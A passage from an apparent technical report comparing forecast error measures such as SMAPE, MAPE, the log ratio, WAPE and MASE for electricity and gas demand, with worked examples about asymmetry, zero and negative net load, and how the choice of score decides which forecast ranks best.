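Tornqvist, Vartia and Vartia (1980), in *How Should Relative Changes Be Measured?*, explain the difference in another way. Each symmetric measure they consider divides the difference between two numbers by a mean. SMAPE uses the arithmetic mean, which is 125 for the numbers 100 and 150. The log ratio equals the difference divided by the logarithmic mean, which is 123.3 for the same pair. The logarithmic mean is always below the arithmetic mean when the numbers differ, so a SMAPE term is smaller than the log ratio.

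They prefer the log ratio because it adds up over successive steps. Suppose a utility forecasts 225 MW the day before, lowers the forecast to 150 MW in the morning, and then measures 100 MW. The log ratio is 40.5% for each step and 81.1% from 225 MW to 100 MW, which is the sum of the two steps apart from rounding. SMAPE is 40% for each step but 76.9% from 225 MW to 100 MW. Among measures that agree with ordinary percentages for small changes, only the log ratio adds up in this way.

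### Slight for a grid, large for a home

If a forecast misses by a share p of the actual, the SMAPE term is 2p/(2 + p) when the forecast is too high and 2p/(2 − p) when it is too low. The table gives both for four sizes of error, along with the absolute log ratio in percent for comparison. MAPE equals the first column in every case.

| Error as a share of the actual | SMAPE, forecast too high | SMAPE, forecast too low | Log ratio, forecast too high | Log ratio, forecast too low |
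|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.9% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 10.5% | 9.5% | 10.5% |
| 50% | 40.0% | 66.7% | 40.5% | 69.3% |
| 90% | 62.1% | 163.6% | 64.2% | 230.3% |

A national operator's day-ahead errors are mostly smaller than those in the first row. In Kazmi and Tao's comparison, the Belgian operator's errors averaged about 2.5% of demand. With errors of that size, SMAPE would be 2.47% if every forecast were too high and 2.53% if every forecast were too low. That gap could matter only when comparing forecasters who were nearly tied.

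Errors at the Delft university building were around 15%. In SMAPE, a 15% error counts as 14.0% if the forecast is too high and 16.2% if it is too low. That gap is larger than some of the differences between models. The two versions of TimesFM 3.0 that swapped places under SMAPE were only 0.33 points apart. The direction of their errors could have caused the swap, but so could SMAPE's heavier weight on hours of low demand.

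Forecasts for single homes are often off by half the actual use, and with errors that large, SMAPE's asymmetry can reverse the ranking of two forecasts. Suppose a home uses 10 kWh in a day, and one forecaster predicts 5 kWh while another predicts 18 kWh. The second forecast has the larger error, 8 kWh against 5 kWh, but the lower SMAPE term, 57.1% against 66.7%. Any forecast between 10 and 20 kWh would score better than the forecast of 5 kWh.

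SMAPE also becomes less sensitive as a forecast rises far above the actual. *Time Series Forecasting via Learning Convolutionally Low-Rank Models* (2021) gives an example with two actuals of 1 and forecasts of 10 and 1. The SMAPE is 81.8%, while the RMSE divided by the mean actual is 636%. If the first forecast were 100, its error would be eleven times as large, but SMAPE would rise only to 98%. SMAPE becomes more sensitive as a forecast falls further below the actual. For an actual of 100, lowering the forecast from 100 to 90 adds 10.5 points to that forecast's SMAPE term, while lowering it from 20 to 10 adds 30 points.

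The same effect appears in epidemic forecasting. *A Framework for Evaluating Epidemic Forecasts* (2017) compares scores for predicted epidemic curves, plots SMAPE around an observed outbreak, and concludes that SMAPE is significantly biased towards large forecasts.

### The debate since 1985

The statistician Rob Hyndman traces the history of this argument in *Errors on percentage errors*, a post on his blog Hyndsight. As far as he knows, Scott Armstrong was the first to complain about MAPE, writing in 1985 that it favours forecasts below the actual value. Armstrong proposed an "adjusted MAPE" that divides the error by the average of the actual and forecast values. For positive values, this is the same as today's SMAPE.

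Armstrong's complaint had merit, even though MAPE gives errors of equal size around the same actual value the same penalty. A forecast of a positive quantity can be at most 100% too low, but it can be 900% too high, so MAPE limits the penalty for low forecasts but not for high ones. Tofallis (2015) explains in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection and model estimation* that choosing between methods by MAPE therefore systematically favours those that predict too low.

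In *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, Armstrong and Collopy (1992) repeated the criticism of MAPE but, as Hyndman notes, did not mention the adjusted version. They compared error measures on 191 economic series and recommended one that divides each error by the error of a no-change forecast.

In 1993 Spyros Makridakis, who organised the M series of forecasting competitions, proposed almost the same formula as Armstrong and named it the symmetric MAPE. He argued that MAPE penalises errors above the actual more than equal errors below it. In his example, an actual of 150 with a forecast of 100 gives a MAPE of 33%, and an actual of 100 with a forecast of 150 gives 50%. The error is 50 both times, but the actual is different, so the example only shows that MAPE changes when the actual and the forecast are swapped. Much of the later disagreement comes from his use of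 this example to support a claim about errors above and below the same actual.

Goodwin and Lawton (1999), in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric MAPE*, compared errors above and below the same actual value and found SMAPE "far from symmetric", particularly for large errors. Hyndman illustrates their point with an actual value of 100 and forecasts of 110 and 90, which have the same MAPE but different SMAPEs. Goodwin and Lawton also showed that SMAPE does not always rise with the absolute error. In the table above, for example, a forecast 90% too high has a lower SMAPE than one 50% too low.

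SMAPE was nevertheless one of the measures used in the M3 competition, published in 2000. Anne Koehler repeated Goodwin and Lawton's objection in a 2001 commentary on the competition. In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler (2006) recommended against every measure used in the M and M3 competitions. They proposed dividing each forecast error by the average absolute error of a naive forecast on the data used for fitting.

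Hyndman admits that his 2006 paper with Koehler wrongly described MAPE as penalising positive errors more heavily. MAPE penalises negative errors more heavily, which occur when the forecast is too high. He suspects that he and Koehler were thinking of a forecast that is too high as a positive error.

Hyndman concludes that the choice between kinds of symmetry "depends entirely on the problem", and he does not find the argument over it very useful. He would use MAPE where it makes sense and scaled errors otherwise. An energy supplier that pays the same price for each megawatt-hour of surplus and shortfall wants equal errors in MWh to count equally, as they do in MAE. If shortfalls cost more, as *How to predict and optimise with asymmetric error metrics* (2022) found for peak hours in an energy scheduling competition, SMAPE's heavier penalty on forecasts that are too low is at least in the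 right direction, a possibility that Hewamalage and colleagues also raise. But the formula sets the size of the extra penalty, so it would match the supplier's costs only by chance.

Patrick Bower, a supply-chain director, argued in a 2025 opinion piece in the practitioners' journal Foresight that asymmetric measures do not influence forecasters. About 20 years earlier, he had led a consulting team that studied several businesses, and all of them forecast too much demand, whichever accuracy measure they used. He blames the optimism of sales and marketing teams, and suspects that few of their members know how the measures are calculated.

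Bower relies on memory and gives no figures, but the point about people is plausible. It does not carry over to automated forecasting. An engineer who tries 200 versions of a household model and keeps the one with the lowest SMAPE may well end up with one that predicts too high, without anyone intending it.

The next issue of Foresight had a special feature on SMAPE, which opened with Hyndman's (2025) recap of the history, also titled *Errors on Percentage Errors*. Kolassa (2026), in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, then called SMAPE "either unnecessary or dangerous" and advised against using it. His main examples are products that sell in small numbers, often zero. "Unnecessary" is fair at grid level, where SMAPE and MAPE differ by a fraction of a percentage point.

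### Contradictory advice in reviews and software

*Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023), a review, says SMAPE balances the penalties for predictions that are too high and too low. It recommends SMAPE for energy demand because generating too much wastes resources and generating too little can cause blackouts. The developers of the forecasting library Yohou write in *Forecast Accuracy* that SMAPE "addresses the asymmetry" of MAPE. That is only partly correct. Swapping the forecast and the actual value leaves SMAPE unchanged, but equal errors above and below the same actual value get different scores.

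The third account, permetrics' *SMAPE*, is the documentation for another software library, and it gets the direction wrong. It states that all versions of SMAPE penalise forecasts above the actual more heavily than forecasts below it. In its sample data, one actual is 7 and its forecast is 8, which gives an error of 2 × 1/15 = 13.3%. A forecast of 6 would give 2 × 1/13 = 15.4%. The four versions in the library differ only by constant factors, so the low forecast has the larger error in all of them.

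The warning would be right if the forecast stayed the same and demand varied. With a forecast of 100, SMAPE is 66.7% if actual demand is 50 and 40% if it is 150. This matters to a forecaster who does not yet know the actual demand, because it affects which forecast has the lowest expected SMAPE. But an engineer comparing two finished models on the same test data is comparing different forecasts against the same demand. An engineer who relied on the warning would expect SMAPE to favour the model that predicts too low, when it favours the one that predicts too high.

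### The log of forecast over actual

Tofallis recommends replacing percentage errors with the logarithm of the accuracy ratio, ln(f/y). It is positive when the forecast is too high and negative when it is too low, and swapping f and y only changes the sign. Its average therefore measures bias. For forecaster B, the average is 0.081, so B's forecasts were typically e^0.081 − 1 = 8.5% above demand. The average of the absolute values measures accuracy. It is 8.1% for B and 9.2% for C, the same as their SMAPEs to one decimal place.

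Tofallis tested the measure on simulated data whose scatter grows in proportion to the value, and found it much better than MAPE at choosing the right model. Household demand may resemble such data, since a home that uses 30 kWh a day has more room to vary than one that uses 5 kWh. *Alternatives to accuracy and bias metrics based on percentage errors*, a Los Alamos report on models of the Earth's radiation belts, recommends medians of the log ratio instead of averages. A median keeps a few extreme values from distorting the score, but an operator might care most about the hours that produced them.

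The log ratio doesn't help readers who want equal errors in kWh to count equally. As the table shows, a forecast 90% too low has a log-ratio error 3.6 times as large as one 90% too high, compared with 2.6 times under SMAPE.

The log ratio also has no upper limit. If a family that normally uses 10 kWh a day goes away and the meter records 0.1 kWh against a forecast of 10 kWh, the SMAPE term is 196% and the log ratio is 461%. If the forecaster squares the log ratios, as in least-squares fitting, that one day counts as much as about 2,300 days with forecasts 10% too high. The log ratio is undefined for a reading of exactly zero, like those from the homes in Erbil.

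Fitting a model to log ratios by least squares also makes its forecasts too low on average. Tofallis proves that such a regression predicts the geometric mean of demand, which is below the ordinary mean whenever demand varies. If 1,000 homes are each equally likely to use 5 or 20 kWh tomorrow, the geometric mean is √(5 × 20) = 10 kWh and the ordinary mean is 12.5 kWh. A supplier who added up the 1,000 forecasts would buy 10,000 kWh, but the homes would use about 12,500 kWh.

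## What happens to SMAPE when demand is near zero or negative?

Some forecasters choose SMAPE because it is defined when demand is zero, while MAPE and the log ratio are not. But at zero demand, SMAPE is 200% for every forecast except zero itself, so it gives almost no information about accuracy. When local generation pushes net load below zero, every forecast with the wrong sign also gets 200%.

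### Where demand reaches zero

An empty home uses almost no electricity, and if the owner has switched off the fridge, the meter reads exactly zero. Gas and heat meters can stay at zero for weeks, because a boiler that only heats rooms burns no gas in summer. On a feeder with many rooftop solar panels, net load may drop below zero in the morning and rise back above it in the afternoon, so a sunny day can have two periods of near-zero values.

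Demand can also be negative across whole regions. In South Australia, rooftop panels supply so much electricity that the market operator, AEMO, tracks operational demand, the demand left for the rest of the grid. AEMO's *2025 South Australian Electricity Report* (2025) gives a record low of −209 MW on Saturday 19 October 2024, and attributes it to mild weather, low weekend use, strong sun and outages at large industrial sites. AEMO's *Renewables supply more than half of quarterly energy supply* (2026) reports a new record of −263 MW in the last quarter of 2025. Energy-Storage.news' *Grid security trumps battery storage economics as AEMO directs Torrens Island operations* (2025) reports 112 hours of negative demand between January and November 2025, typically in spring, when few people need heating or cooling.

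Demand can also come very close to zero in winter. Vorrath and Hannam (2026), in *Mild winter and abundant rooftop solar sends grid demand to record lows*, reported grid demand of 2 MW in one state. This was South Australia at 1:30 p.m. on 31 August, according to Goodlede's *Rooftop solar meets 99.9% of South Australia electricity demand* (2026). The state's demand had peaked at 3,274 MW on a February evening the year before, so a forecaster there has to cover a range from below zero to more than 3 GW.

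### The ceiling at 200%

When actual demand is zero, the SMAPE term is 2|f| / |f|, which is 200% for any nonzero forecast f. For an empty house that uses no electricity, a forecast of 0.01 kWh therefore scores the same as a forecast of 5 kWh. Hewamalage and colleagues conclude that using SMAPE on series with zeros in effect calls for forecasts of exactly zero, for example from a model that estimates the probability of a zero separately.

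A forecast with the wrong sign also gets the maximum score. If y is negative and f is positive, |y − f| = |y| + |f|, so the term is always 2, or 200%. For example, a forecast of 0.1 GW for a net load of −0.2 GW scores 200%, although the error is only 0.3 GW. A forecast of 10 GW for a net load of 0.3 GW has a much larger error, 9.7 GW, but scores 188%.

For South Australia's record low of −263 MW, forecasts of 10 MW and 1,500 MW would both score 200%. At the winter low of 2 MW, a forecast of 10 MW would score 133%, although an 8 MW error hardly matters to a grid the size of South Australia's. A forecast 300 MW too low at the February peak would score only 9.6%.

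Such hours raise the average SMAPE more when the test set contains more of them. If a forecaster had predicted the wrong sign in all 112 negative hours of 2025, those hours would have added about 2.9 points to SMAPE over the period, more than the Belgian operator's average day-ahead error of about 2.5%. In the Erbil household data, where 90 of 70,718 daily readings were exactly zero, the zeros could add at most 0.25 points to a score pooled over all homes. But a home that is empty and switched off for five weeks of a one-year test gets 19 extra points from those weeks.

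Because SMAPE saturates at 200%, it also penalizes sensible, cautious forecasts. If a feeder's net load at noon is equally likely to be 50 kW or −50 kW, a forecast of 0 kW always scores 200%. A forecast of 50 kW scores either 0% or 200%, averaging 100%. The two forecasts are equally good by MAE, and the forecast of zero is better by RMSE.

The underlying problem is that a percentage needs a meaningful zero. Zero demand means that nobody is using energy, but net load is zero whenever local generation equals local use. The table shows a house that uses 1 kWh in an hour, with a forecast of 1.2 kWh, at increasing levels of solar output. The solar forecast is perfect, so the error in net load is 0.2 kWh throughout.

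| Solar output (kWh) | Net load (kWh) | Forecast net load (kWh) | SMAPE term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 18.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 33.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 100% |
| 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 200% |
| 2.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 | 22.2% |

SMAPE rises elevenfold and then falls, although the forecasts are equally good in every row. Percentage errors for temperatures in degrees Celsius have the same defect near freezing. MAE and RMSE depend only on the difference between y and f, so they are the same in every row.

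### When the actual and the forecast are both zero

When the forecast and the actual reading are both zero, the forecast is perfect, but its SMAPE term is 0/0, which is undefined. The usual workarounds, listed in the review *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning*, are to leave out the term, give it a special value, or add a small constant to the denominator. Yohou's *SymmetricMeanAbsolutePercentageError* scorer adds a constant. Hewamalage and colleagues note that some MAPE software goes further and skips every step where the actual value is zero. *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (2013), a paper on products that sell only occasionally, objects that excluding those periods hides a forecast's true errors.

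These conventions can decide which forecaster ranks higher. For example, a home is empty and uses 0 kWh on the first day, then uses 10 kWh on each of the next three. Forecaster D predicts 0 kWh for the first day and 5 kWh for each of the others. Forecaster E predicts 0.1 kWh and then 10.5 kWh. E is far more accurate, with an MAE of 0.4 kWh against 3.75 kWh for D.

| Treatment of zeros | SMAPE of D | SMAPE of E | Lower score |
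|---|---|---|---|
| Set 0/0 to 0% | 50.0% | 53.7% | D |
| Leave out 0/0 terms only | 66.7% | 53.7% | E |
| Leave out every day with an actual of zero | 66.7% | 4.9% | E |
| Add 0.1 kWh to the denominator | 49.7% | 28.6% | E |
| Add 0.000001 kWh to the denominator | 50.0% | 53.7% | D |

Leaving out 0/0 terms raises D's SMAPE because it removes D's only perfect day from the average. The more often a forecaster correctly predicts zero, the more perfect days this convention discards.

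The effect of a constant in the denominator depends on the unit. If the same four days are in watt-hours and the software still adds 0.1, the constant is a thousand times smaller relative to the data. D then scores 50.0% and E 53.6%, so D again has the lower error. Readers therefore need to know both the constant and the scale of the data. *Designing a double deep reinforcement learning selection tool for resilient demand prediction* (2026), which describes a system that learns to choose between forecasting models, modifies the denominator with a constant of 0.1 because both of its datasets contain values close to zero that make SMAPE unstable. The constant follows an earlier experimental protocol.

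### Formula variants and negative values

The absolute values in SMAPE's denominator make no difference when demand and forecasts are positive, and several published versions omit or move them. On Hyndsight, Hyndman compares the versions in Armstrong (1985), Flores (1986), Makridakis (1993), Makridakis and Hibon's report on the M3 competition (2000), and an unpublished paper by Chen and Yang (2004). The table applies each version to the net load of −0.2 GW with a forecast of 0.1 GW.

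| Version | Term | Score for −0.2 GW and 0.1 GW | Range the authors gave | Actual range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong | 2\|y − f\| / (y + f) | −600% | 0 to 200% | no limit either way |
| Flores | \|y − f\| / (y + f) | −300% | at most 100% | no limit either way |
| Makridakis | 2\|y − f\| / \|y + f\| | 600% | | 0 upwards, no limit |
| Makridakis and Hibon | 2\|y − f\| / (y + f) | −600% | −200% to 200% | no limit either way |
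| Chen and Yang | 2\|y − f\| / (\|y\| + \|f\|) | 200% | 0 to 200% | 0 to 200% |

A negative term lowers the average, so a bad forecast can improve a forecaster's score. If 23 hours of a day score 10% each and the remaining hour scores −600%, Armstrong's formula gives −15.4% for the day, which is lower than a perfect forecast's 0%. If actual demand is −0.2 GW and the forecast is 0.2 GW, y + f is zero and every version except Chen and Yang's divides by zero.

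Hyndman calls Chen and Yang's version, which is defined at the start of this report, the most sensible if anyone is to use SMAPE at all. The differences between definitions have affected real results. All the data in the M3 competition were positive, but some forecasts were negative, and Hyndman could not reproduce the published scores with any of the definitions. According to the permetrics documentation, the formula with separate absolute values comes from Armstrong and was used in M3, but Hyndman finds no absolute values in the denominator of either Armstrong's or M3's formula. Analysts with net-load data should therefore check a program's code, because the formula it uses may not match the one it cites.

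### When zero is the best forecast

Kolassa argues against SMAPE partly because it is 200% whenever the actual value is zero. He adds that, for data in whole units, the forecast with the lowest expected SMAPE is always a whole number. If zeros are frequent enough, that forecast is zero, which he calls typically useless.

A car charger shows how the zero forecast arises. In a given half-hour it draws a fixed amount a with probability 1 − p, and nothing with probability p. With 0/0 counted as 0%, a forecast of zero is perfect when the charger is off and scores 200% when it is on:

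expected SMAPE of forecasting 0 = 200% × (1 − p)

Any positive forecast scores 200% when the charger is off. The best positive forecast is a, which is perfect when the charger is on:

expected SMAPE of forecasting a = 200% × p

Forecasting zero has the lower expected score when p exceeds one half. The table gives the figures for a charger that has a 60% probability of being off and otherwise uses 3.5 kWh, so its average use is 1.4 kWh.

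| Forecast (kWh) | Expected SMAPE | Expected absolute error (kWh) | Root of expected squared error (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1.40 | 2.21 |
| 1.4 | 154% | 1.68 | 1.71 |
| 3.5 | 120% | 2.10 | 2.71 |

A supplier that added up the zero forecasts for 1,000 such customers would buy no electricity for their chargers, which would use about 1,400 kWh. The average use is the right forecast for the supplier, but it has the worst SMAPE of the three forecasts.

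The answer changes if the software leaves out 0/0 terms. A forecast of zero then scores 200% on the half-hours that remain, while a forecast of 3.5 kWh still scores 120%, so the supplier would buy 3,500 kWh. Kolassa (2023) makes the corresponding point about MAPE in *How We Deal with Zero Actuals Has a Huge Impact*.

The same thing happens when demand is only close to zero. A charger that draws 0.02 kWh on standby and 3.5 kWh when charging produces no 0/0 terms, but forecasting either value when the other occurs gives a SMAPE of 198%. Forecasting the more likely of the two values therefore still gives the lowest expected SMAPE.

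MAE also favours zero here, because the forecast that minimizes expected absolute error is the median, and the median is zero when demand is zero more than half the time. SMAPE can favour zero even when the median is positive. Imagine a holiday cottage that uses no gas on 40% of days, 5 kWh for hot water on 30%, and 45 kWh for hot water and heating on 30%. The median is 5 kWh. A forecast of 5 kWh has an expected SMAPE of 0.4 × 200% + 0.3 × 160% = 128%, and so does a forecast of 45 kWh, but a forecast of zero has 0.6 × 200% = 120%. In general, if the best positive forecast has an average SMAPE of m on the days with demand, zero is the better forecast when

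p > (200% − m) / (400% − m)

If a customer uses a fixed amount on active days, m is 0% and the threshold is 0.5. For the cottage, m is 80% and the threshold is 0.375. The harder it is to predict how much a customer will use on active days, the fewer zeros it takes to make zero the best forecast.

The whole-number result matters for meters that report in coarse steps, such as whole cubic metres of gas. It follows from the slope of the expected score between two neighbouring possible values:

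slope = 4 × [ Σ P(y)·y/(f + y)² for y below f − Σ P(y)·y/(f + y)² for y above f ]

P(y) is the probability of the value y. Where the slope is zero, the sums over values below and above the forecast f are equal. If f rises slightly, every term shrinks, but the terms with smaller y shrink by a larger proportion, so the slope becomes negative. The point is therefore a peak of the expected score, and the lowest expected score must be at one of the possible values. For example, if a home uses 2 m³ of gas with probability 0.55 and 3 m³ with probability 0.45, the best forecast by SMAPE is 2 m³. For 1,000 such homes, the forecasts add up to 2,000 m³, but expected use is 2,450 m³.

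### Modifying the denominator

Smyl (2025), in *Sparse-Proof sMAPE*, proposes a modified SMAPE, called msMAPE, for series that contain both large values and many zeros. He intends it for forecasts and actuals that are never negative. Household gas use and the electricity demand of a home without solar panels are never negative, but the net load of South Australia or of a feeder with a lot of rooftop solar can be.

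In *Know Your Errors!*, Kolassa (2025) recommends simulating how an error measure behaves in a variety of situations before relying on it. The charger example is small enough to work out by hand for the simplest modification, adding a constant to the denominator. With a constant of 0.1 kWh, the expected score is 78% for a forecast of zero, 146% for the average of 1.4 kWh, and 117% for 3.5 kWh. The constant gets rid of 0/0 and lowers the score of a 0.01 kWh forecast for an idle charger from 200% to 18%, but a forecast of zero still has the best expected score.

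A larger constant would not change this. As the constant c becomes large compared with demand, every denominator is close to c, and the score approaches 200% × MAE / c. The modified SMAPE then ranks forecasters as MAE does, and the forecast that minimises expected MAE is the median, which is zero for the charger's demand. Adding a constant therefore moves SMAPE some way towards MAE, but someone has to choose and report the constant. Forecasters who want that behaviour can use MAE directly.

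### What price and net-load forecasters do

Wholesale electricity prices also fall to zero and below, often when solar or wind output is high, so researchers who forecast prices faced this problem early. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020), a review of the field, criticizes MAPE because low prices dominate it, whatever the size of the errors in money. The review favors measures based on absolute errors because traders' costs usually grow in proportion to the error.

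The review also says that SMAPE, like any percentage measure, has an undefined mean and infinite variance. This can be true of MAPE and of the formulas that divide by y + f, because their denominators can be arbitrarily close to zero. But the version that uses |y| + |f| always lies between 0 and 200%, so its mean and variance are finite. Saturation is a better argument against that version.

Price forecasting papers still differ in how they handle zeros. *NSW-EPNews* (2025), a benchmark for prices in the Australian state of New South Wales, removes zero prices before it computes MAPE. That avoids division by zero but keeps prices just above zero. A forecast of 20 dollars for a price of 10 cents has a percentage error of 19,900%, and one such case in a thousand adds about 20 percentage points to the average. *Benchmarking Pre-Trained Time Series Models for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025)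 ranks its models by SMAPE as well as MAE and RMSE, and gives robustness to zeros as a reason. It uses the formula without the factor 2, so any nonzero forecast of a zero price scores 100%.

De Vilmarest, Browell and colleagues (2023) reject MAPE in *Adaptive Probabilistic Forecasting of Electricity (Net-)Load* because regional net load in Great Britain can be close to zero or negative. To combine regions of different sizes, they divide each region's total absolute error by the total absolute error of a constant forecast equal to the region's mean, and average the results over regions. Adding the same constant to every load and forecast changes neither total, so the measure works for any mix of positive and negative values.

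They treat squared errors in the same way, and the result is closely related to R-squared:

normalized RMSE = √( 1 − average R-squared over regions )

It therefore inherits R-squared's weak baseline and its sensitivity to regions where net load hardly varies.

### Dividing by total demand

The weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE) also avoids tiny denominators, because it divides the total absolute error by total demand over the test period. In the four-day example, it is 50% for forecaster D and 5.3% for forecaster E, which agrees with common sense. No convention for zeros is necessary. A forecast of zero throughout has a WAPE of exactly 100%, a useful reference point for a household.

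Hewamalage and colleagues note that WAPE is undefined only if total demand over the forecast period is zero. For ordinary demand, this happens when, for example, a home stands empty throughout. Net load can also total zero because positive and negative hours cancel. If net load over six hours is 3, 1, −2, −3, 0 and 2 GW and every forecast misses by 0.5 GW, the total error is 3 GW and total net load is 1 GW, so WAPE is 300%. With one more hour at −1 GW, the total would be zero and WAPE undefined. Dividing by the sum of absolute values, 11 GW over the six hours, gives 27%, but adding a constant load that every forecaster predicts perfectly would still change that figure.

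### Dividing by a baseline's error

Scaled errors depend only on forecast errors, not percentages, so they work when demand is zero or negative. Hyndman and Koehler's mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the forecast's MAE by the naive forecast's MAE on the fitting data. The relative MAE divides it by the naive forecast's MAE on the test set, and equals one minus the skill score for absolute errors. A relative MAE below 1 means the forecast had a lower MAE than the naive one on the test set.

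MASE fails when the naive forecast made no errors on the fitting data. *A New Metric for Lumpy and Intermittent Demand Forecasts* (2020) warns that MASE and its squared-error counterpart can then involve division by zero. This happens, for example, when a gas boiler was off for the whole fitting period. If the boiler ran on just one or two of those days, MASE is defined but very large, because the winter forecast errors are divided by a tiny average error from the summer.

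MASE also depends on how much history a forecaster uses, as *Bridging an energy system model with an ensemble deep-learning approach* (2024) points out in a study of electricity prices. Suppose two household models both have a test MAE of 0.4 kWh. One was fitted to a full year, in which the naive forecast's MAE was 0.8 kWh, and the other to a summer, in which it was 0.2 kWh. Their MASEs are 0.5 and 2, although the forecasts are equally accurate. The study therefore prefers the relative MAE, whose denominator is the same for every forecaster, but it also reports SMAPE because its prices include zeros.

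The relative MAE fails when the naive forecast is perfect, or nearly so, on the test set. *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* explains that dividing each error by the naive forecast's error at the same time step often gives an undefined result for series with many zeros, because the naive forecast has no error when it copies a zero to predict a zero. Averaging each set of errors before dividing avoids this unless the naive forecast is right at every step.

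Chen, Twycross and Garibaldi (2017), in *A new accuracy measure based on bounded relative error*, offer a compromise that keeps the step-by-step comparison. Let e be the forecast's error and e* the baseline's error at the same step. Each term is

|e| / (|e| + |e*|)

which lies between 0 and 1. In an empty home, however, copying yesterday's zero gives e* = 0, so the term is 1 whether the forecast missed by 0.01 kWh or by 5 kWh. The saturation that troubles SMAPE returns in another form, and a perfect forecast gives 0/0.

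A single home can distort the average relative MAE over many homes. If 37 homes have a relative MAE of 0.8, and a 38th that is almost always empty has an MAE of 0.05 kWh for the model and 0.001 kWh for the copy, the last home's ratio is 50. The ordinary average is then 2.1, which suggests that the model is much worse than copying. The geometric mean, the usual average for ratios, is 0.89. It doesn't work if any ratio is zero or infinite, so homes where either forecaster is perfect have to be reported separately.

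For a single series, WAPE, MASE and the relative MAE are all multiples of MAE, so the median minimizes each of them. A presentation by the software company SAP (2016) warns that they therefore lead to biased forecasts for series with many zeros. It illustrates this with simulated counts that average 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6 per period, for which the best forecast by MAE is always zero. For the car chargers, too, the forecast with the lowest possible WAPE is zero for every customer. A supplier who needs the right total should use squared errors, which the mean minimizes, and divide them by a baseline's squared error if the series differ in size.

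## Why can R-squared and SMAPE rank the same forecasters in opposite order?

R-squared and SMAPE can rank two forecasters in opposite order even on a large grid, where demand stays far from zero. In the four-hour example from the first section, demand is 20, 25, 40 and 60 GW. Forecaster B is 3 GW too high in each of the first three hours and exactly right at the peak. Forecaster A is exactly right in the first three hours but predicts 52 GW at the peak, 8 GW too low.

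| Actual (GW) | A's forecast | A's squared error | A's SMAPE term | B's forecast | B's squared error | B's SMAPE term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0% | 23 | 9 | 14.0% |
| 25 | 25 | 0 | 0% | 28 | 9 | 11.3% |
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 0% | 43 | 9 | 7.2% |
| 60 | 52 | 64 | 14.3% | 60 | 0 | 0% |
| **Score** | | R-squared 0.934 | SMAPE 3.6% | | R-squared 0.972 | SMAPE 8.1% |

B wins on R-squared because A's single miss is 64 when squared, while the squares of B's three misses add up to 27. A wins on SMAPE because SMAPE divides by the level of demand, so A's 8 GW miss at the peak counts as 14.3%, hardly more than the 14.0% for B's 3 GW miss at 20 GW. The two scores would disagree for any miss by A at the peak between 5.2 and 16.8 GW. With a smaller miss A would win on both, and with a larger one B would.

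Squaring the errors, as R-squared does, and dividing them, as SMAPE does, can each reverse a ranking on its own. A has the lower mean absolute error (MAE), which involves neither step, at 2.00 GW against 2.25 GW, so squaring is enough to explain why A does worse on R-squared. To see the effect of dividing, suppose forecaster G predicts 23 GW in the 20 GW hour, forecaster H predicts 56 GW in the 60 GW hour, and both are otherwise perfect. G has the smaller error and does better on R-squared (0.991 against 0.983) and MAE (0.75 GW against 1.00 GW). But H does better on SMAPE, 1.7% against 3.5%, because H's error came when demand was high.

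The choice between A and B depends on the consequences of their errors. An operator who has to find reserve power at the evening peak would prefer B, because A's forecast is 8 GW too low when demand is highest. A supplier who pays the same price for every megawatt-hour of error would slightly prefer A.

### Each score has its own best forecast

R-squared and SMAPE can also rank two forecasters in opposite order when both have the same information. Tomorrow's demand is uncertain, so a forecaster's knowledge of it amounts to a probability distribution, which a point forecast reduces to one number. The optimal point forecast is the number with the best expected score. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) showed how much that number depends on the score, and how misleading a comparison can be when forecasters aren't told which score will be used.

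For squared error, the optimum follows from one line of algebra:

expected squared error = variance of demand + (mean of demand − f)²

The forecaster cannot change the variance of demand, so the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of the possible demand values at each time step. This forecast also gives the best expected R-squared, because the denominator of R-squared is the same for every forecaster on a given test set.

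Raising the forecast by a small amount increases the absolute error by that amount if demand turns out below the forecast, and reduces it by the same amount if demand turns out above. The two effects cancel when demand is equally likely to fall on either side, so the best forecast is the median. MAPE weights each possible demand y by 1/y, so low outcomes count for more and the best forecast is below the median. If the error is instead divided by the forecast, the weight is y and the best forecast is above the median.

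Gneiting demonstrated the problem with a simulated asset whose daily value is

value = Z², where Z is normal with mean 0 and variance σ²

The variance σ² changes daily, depending on the previous day's variance and asset value. In the long run, the asset is worth 1 on average. Three forecasters each predict the asset's value one day ahead, 100,000 times. The statistician knows σ² for the coming day and predicts it, because it is the mean of the asset's value that day. The optimist always predicts 5 and the pessimist always predicts 0.05.

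| Forecaster | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Mean error as a share of the actual | Mean error as a share of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Statistician who knows the score in advance | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The statistician knows the most but has the lowest error only when errors are squared. The pessimist, who ignores the data, has the lowest absolute and percentage errors. The optimist has the lowest error as a share of the forecast. The percentage errors are huge because the asset is sometimes worth almost nothing.

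In the last row, the statistician has the same knowledge but adjusts the forecast to each score. The best forecast is the median, 0.455σ², for absolute error, and 2.366σ² for error as a share of the forecast. For percentage error, the best forecast is as close to zero as possible, and Gneiting uses 0.0000000001. This statistician ranks first or ties for first in every column.

Gneiting says a comparison can be made meaningful if the organiser either announces the score in advance or asks for a particular summary of the distribution, such as the mean, and uses a score for which that summary is optimal. People often do neither. Gneiting also counted 32 papers that compared forecasts in the 2008 volume of the *International Journal of Forecasting*, of which 21 used squared error and 8 used percentage error. In three surveys of businesses from 1995 to 2007, 44% to 52% of respondents used percentage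 error and only 6% to 10% used squared error. A method that ranks first in a journal could therefore rank lower in a company just because the two use different scores.

### Three forecasts for one home

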